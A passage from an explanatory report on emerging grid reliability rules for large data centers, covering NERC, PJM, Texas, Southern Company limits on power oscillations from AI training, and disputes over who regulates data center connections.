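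The modeling requirement is also limited. An owner would have to show that the model has the right settings, but not that it correctly predicts how the site responds to a real fault. The load models for the Virginia data centers got this prediction wrong. Meier describes plans for a later standard that would cover model validation and reports on the causes of unexpected load drops.

CLO-003 may do the most to show how large the power swings are. It requires recorders on all three phases of the supply, where the main transformer meets the grid. These recordings could test the claims Baglino and Miller made to Malik. But the companies only have to hand over the data on request, so the public may never see it.

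NERC is preparing a separate standard on ride-through. Its planned scope includes voltage, frequency, the current a site draws during a disturbance and how quickly demand returns afterwards. Nothing in that scope would limit the swings in power demand from AI training.

### PJM's ride-through proposal

PJM proposed its own rules without waiting for that standard. In August, Howland (2026) reported in *PJM eyes data center, crypto reliability requirements* that PJM was considering ride-through rules because of the July load drop. PJM submitted a proposal to FERC on 16 November. *PJM Proposes New Rules to Protect Grid Reliability* (PJM Inside Lines, 2026) gives a proposed start date of 16 January 2027. New sites of 50 MW or more would have to comply before connecting. Existing ones would have until a year after the start date or their opening, whichever was later.

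The details below come from PJM's *Draft of Ride Through Tariff and Manual Revisions for Large Computational Loads* (2026), dated 1 September, and the November filing may differ. In the draft, the time a data center has to stay connected depends on the voltage at its grid connection:

| Voltage, as a share of normal | Minimum time the site must stay connected |
|---|---|
| Above 120% | None |
| Above 110%, up to 120% | 1 second |
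| 90 to 110% | No time limit |
| 80 to just under 90% | 2 seconds |
| 50 to just under 80% | 0.5 seconds |
| Below 50% | 0.25 seconds |

The dips in Virginia in July 2024 lasted at most 66 milliseconds each, so the draft would have required data centers to stay connected through all of them.

PJM would also ban controls that disconnect a site solely because a set number of dips has occurred. If the equipment can't work without such a limit, the site would have to withstand at least six dips in 90 seconds. That would barely cover the Virginia faults of 2024 and 2026, which each caused six dips in a little over 80 seconds.

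PJM says its proposal would have reduced the impact of the July 2026 event if data centers had followed it. That is convincing for the first and larger drop, which is consistent with sites disconnecting after a third voltage disturbance. It is less certain for the second, which PJM and Dominion attribute to high voltage, because the proposal would still let a site disconnect if the voltage stayed more than 10% above normal for over a second.

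After a dip, a data center would have two seconds to return to at least 90% of its earlier demand. During the dip, its current could exceed its normal maximum for no more than half a second, and could not go above 150% of that maximum. The current limit may be hard to meet with power supplies that draw constant power. The data center in the western US that doubled its current when the voltage halved would have broken this limit if it was running near full load.

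Parts of the draft seem to assume that demand is steady. During a mild disturbance, when the voltage stays within 10% of normal, a site has to keep drawing power "at its pre-disturbance level". The 100 MW site in the example can't literally do that, because its demand halves in every training step. PJM would presumably compare such a site's demand with its usual pattern, but the draft gives no method for this.

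PJM may address changes in normal demand later. In a June order, FERC asked whether PJM needed limits on ramp rates as well as ride-through rules, according to a presentation to PJM's planning committee (Egan and Choi, 2026). PJM Inside Lines lists ramp rates among the requirements still to be developed. To limit the swings in demand caused by AI training, PJM would have to measure demand over fractions of a second.

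### Texas, Ireland and Australia

Texas has had a ride-through rule for large computing sites, NOGRR282, since August 2026. It covers both voltage and frequency. ERCOT's *TAC Report* (2026) shows that the grid operator's board made the rule a priority in December 2025 and that a committee recommended it in April 2026. ERCOT expected to spend $600,000 to $750,000 a year on staff for it.

According to Texas RE, the rule also governs how a site returns to normal, because a sudden jump in demand can cause trouble. A NERC white paper recommends the Texas rule as the starting point for a national standard. Meier says the voltage limits would differ somewhat from the Texas version but be the same nationwide, while the frequency limits would vary between the main grids.

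Ireland's and Australia's rules for large electricity users such as data centers also focus mainly on ride-through. The need is especially clear in Ireland, where a single fault removed about half of the connected data center load. But a site could meet every ride-through requirement and still have large power swings.

### Southern Company's limits on swings

Southern Company, which owns electric utilities in the southeastern US, does limit repeated swings. A data center's demand may oscillate by no more than 10 MW at frequencies from 0.1 to 5 hertz, and by no more than 2.5 MW from 5 to 55 hertz. The lower range includes the usual frequencies of power swings from AI training and the natural oscillations of large grids. The higher range includes many of the frequencies at which turbine shafts vibrate.

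The 100 MW example would break the first limit. How much smoothing it would need depends on how the utility measures an oscillation:

| Measure | Size of the example's component at 0.40 hertz | Cut needed to reach 10 MW |
|---|---|---|
| Amplitude (from the midpoint to the peak) | 31.8 MW | 69% |
| Root mean square (amplitude ÷ √2) | 22.5 MW | 56% |
| Peak to trough (twice the amplitude) | 63.7 MW | 84% |

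(The peak-to-trough figure is larger than the 50 MW swing itself because the faster components partly cancel the peaks of the main one.)

A 90% power floor on the GPUs would meet the limit by any of these measures, because it would shrink the whole swing to 7 MW. Halving the swing, as Google did in its test, wouldn't meet it by any of them. Whether Dominion's pulsing data center would comply could depend on the measure. Its swings of 10 to 15 MW have an amplitude below 10 MW, but they would reach or exceed the limit if the utility measured from peak to trough.

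The example also comes close to the second limit. Its largest component above 5 hertz has an amplitude of 2.2 to 2.4 MW, depending on how quickly the racks' power supplies let demand change. Measured from peak to trough, it would be well over 2.5 MW.

Because the limits are in megawatts, they are much stricter for large sites. If one job filled a 1 GW campus and its demand dropped by half and recovered in every step, the main component of the swing would have an amplitude of 318 MW, and the operator would have to remove 97% of it. Limits in megawatts make sense for the grid because a generator responds to the size of the swing, not to its share of the data center's demand.

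A site that complies could still cause trouble in unfavorable conditions. The most sensitive shaft in the study by Tang and colleagues could tolerate less than half of what Southern Company allows at that frequency. Limits on individual sites also don't control the sites' combined effect, which overloaded a shaft in the simulation by Hossain and colleagues.

### Sites that generate their own power

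The new standards don't cover data centers that run entirely on their own turbines, however large, even though power swings are most likely to break machines there. NERC's definition includes only sites supplied through equipment connected to the public grid. The West Texas campus would initially fall outside the standards.

The rules apply to sites with a grid connection but don't necessarily protect their turbines. For a data center that shares a site with a power plant, PJM would check ride-through where the plant connects to the grid, so the check would miss swings that the plant's own turbines absorb before that point. Even Southern Company's limits could have this gap if the utility measures only the power crossing its connection. An operator could comply by having its turbines adjust their output with every training step, which would keep the grid steady but wear out the turbines.

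The owner has financial reasons to prevent this. Lenders, insurers and turbine manufacturers could also demand power smoothing as a condition of their loans, policies or warranties. They can measure the swings at the turbine, where a grid operator may have no authority.

### The dispute over regulation

Data center companies have challenged PJM's authority before. In 2025 the Data Center Coalition, whose members include Google, Meta and Microsoft, opposed a PJM plan that would have let it cut power to some large customers during shortages. According to Energy Central's *PJM Interconnection's "Non-Capacity-Backed Load" (NCBL) Plan Panned, PJM Revises Sept. 15 (UPDATED)*, the coalition said the plan exceeded PJM's jurisdiction and undermined its market. PJM's market monitor also doubted that companies seeking 99.999% uptime would accept such cuts.

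That objection was to planned power cuts, not ride-through. A ride-through rule requires a data center to keep using electricity, which its operator wants to do anyway. But the jurisdiction question could come up again. The law firm Steptoe's *Accelerating Grid Access for Large Loads* explains that FERC sent separate orders to regional grid operators in June instead of writing one national rule. This let FERC avoid deciding whether it has authority over every large customer's connection to the transmission system.

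PJM's draft would also require the company that buys transmission service to supply a data center to ensure that the site complies, and the transmission owner could set stricter requirements than PJM's. Working through these companies may put PJM on firmer legal ground, but the supplier could be responsible for UPS settings it doesn't control.

Owners also worry about the risk to their equipment and their customers' work, while grid operators consider many disconnections unnecessary. PJM says some happen during routine disturbances that the grid's protective equipment clears correctly. The draft partly addresses the owners' concern by allowing cooling equipment to disconnect when the voltage falls below 35% of normal and allowing sites to protect themselves against long or extreme disturbances.

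Deadlines could be harder to agree on. Some existing sites may need only new settings, but others may need new UPS equipment, and a year is a short time to replace it in a building full of running GPUs. PJM wrote in its September draft that it was looking into extensions, but it also wanted the power to give a site just 90 days to comply if the site was contributing to serious instability. NERC is planning a ride-through standard that would treat sites differently if they are already operating or have signed connection agreements.

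Cooper (2026), in *Grid operators need data center ride-through rules that protect reliability*, argues that firm, predictable rules can protect the grid without slowing development, citing the first sites built to the Texas standard. He runs ON.energy, whose grid-side UPS could help data centers comply, so he has an interest in strict rules. The Texas sites are a reasonable sign that developers can build to the standard, but in November they were only about to start operating, so it wasn't yet known whether they would stay connected during a real fault.
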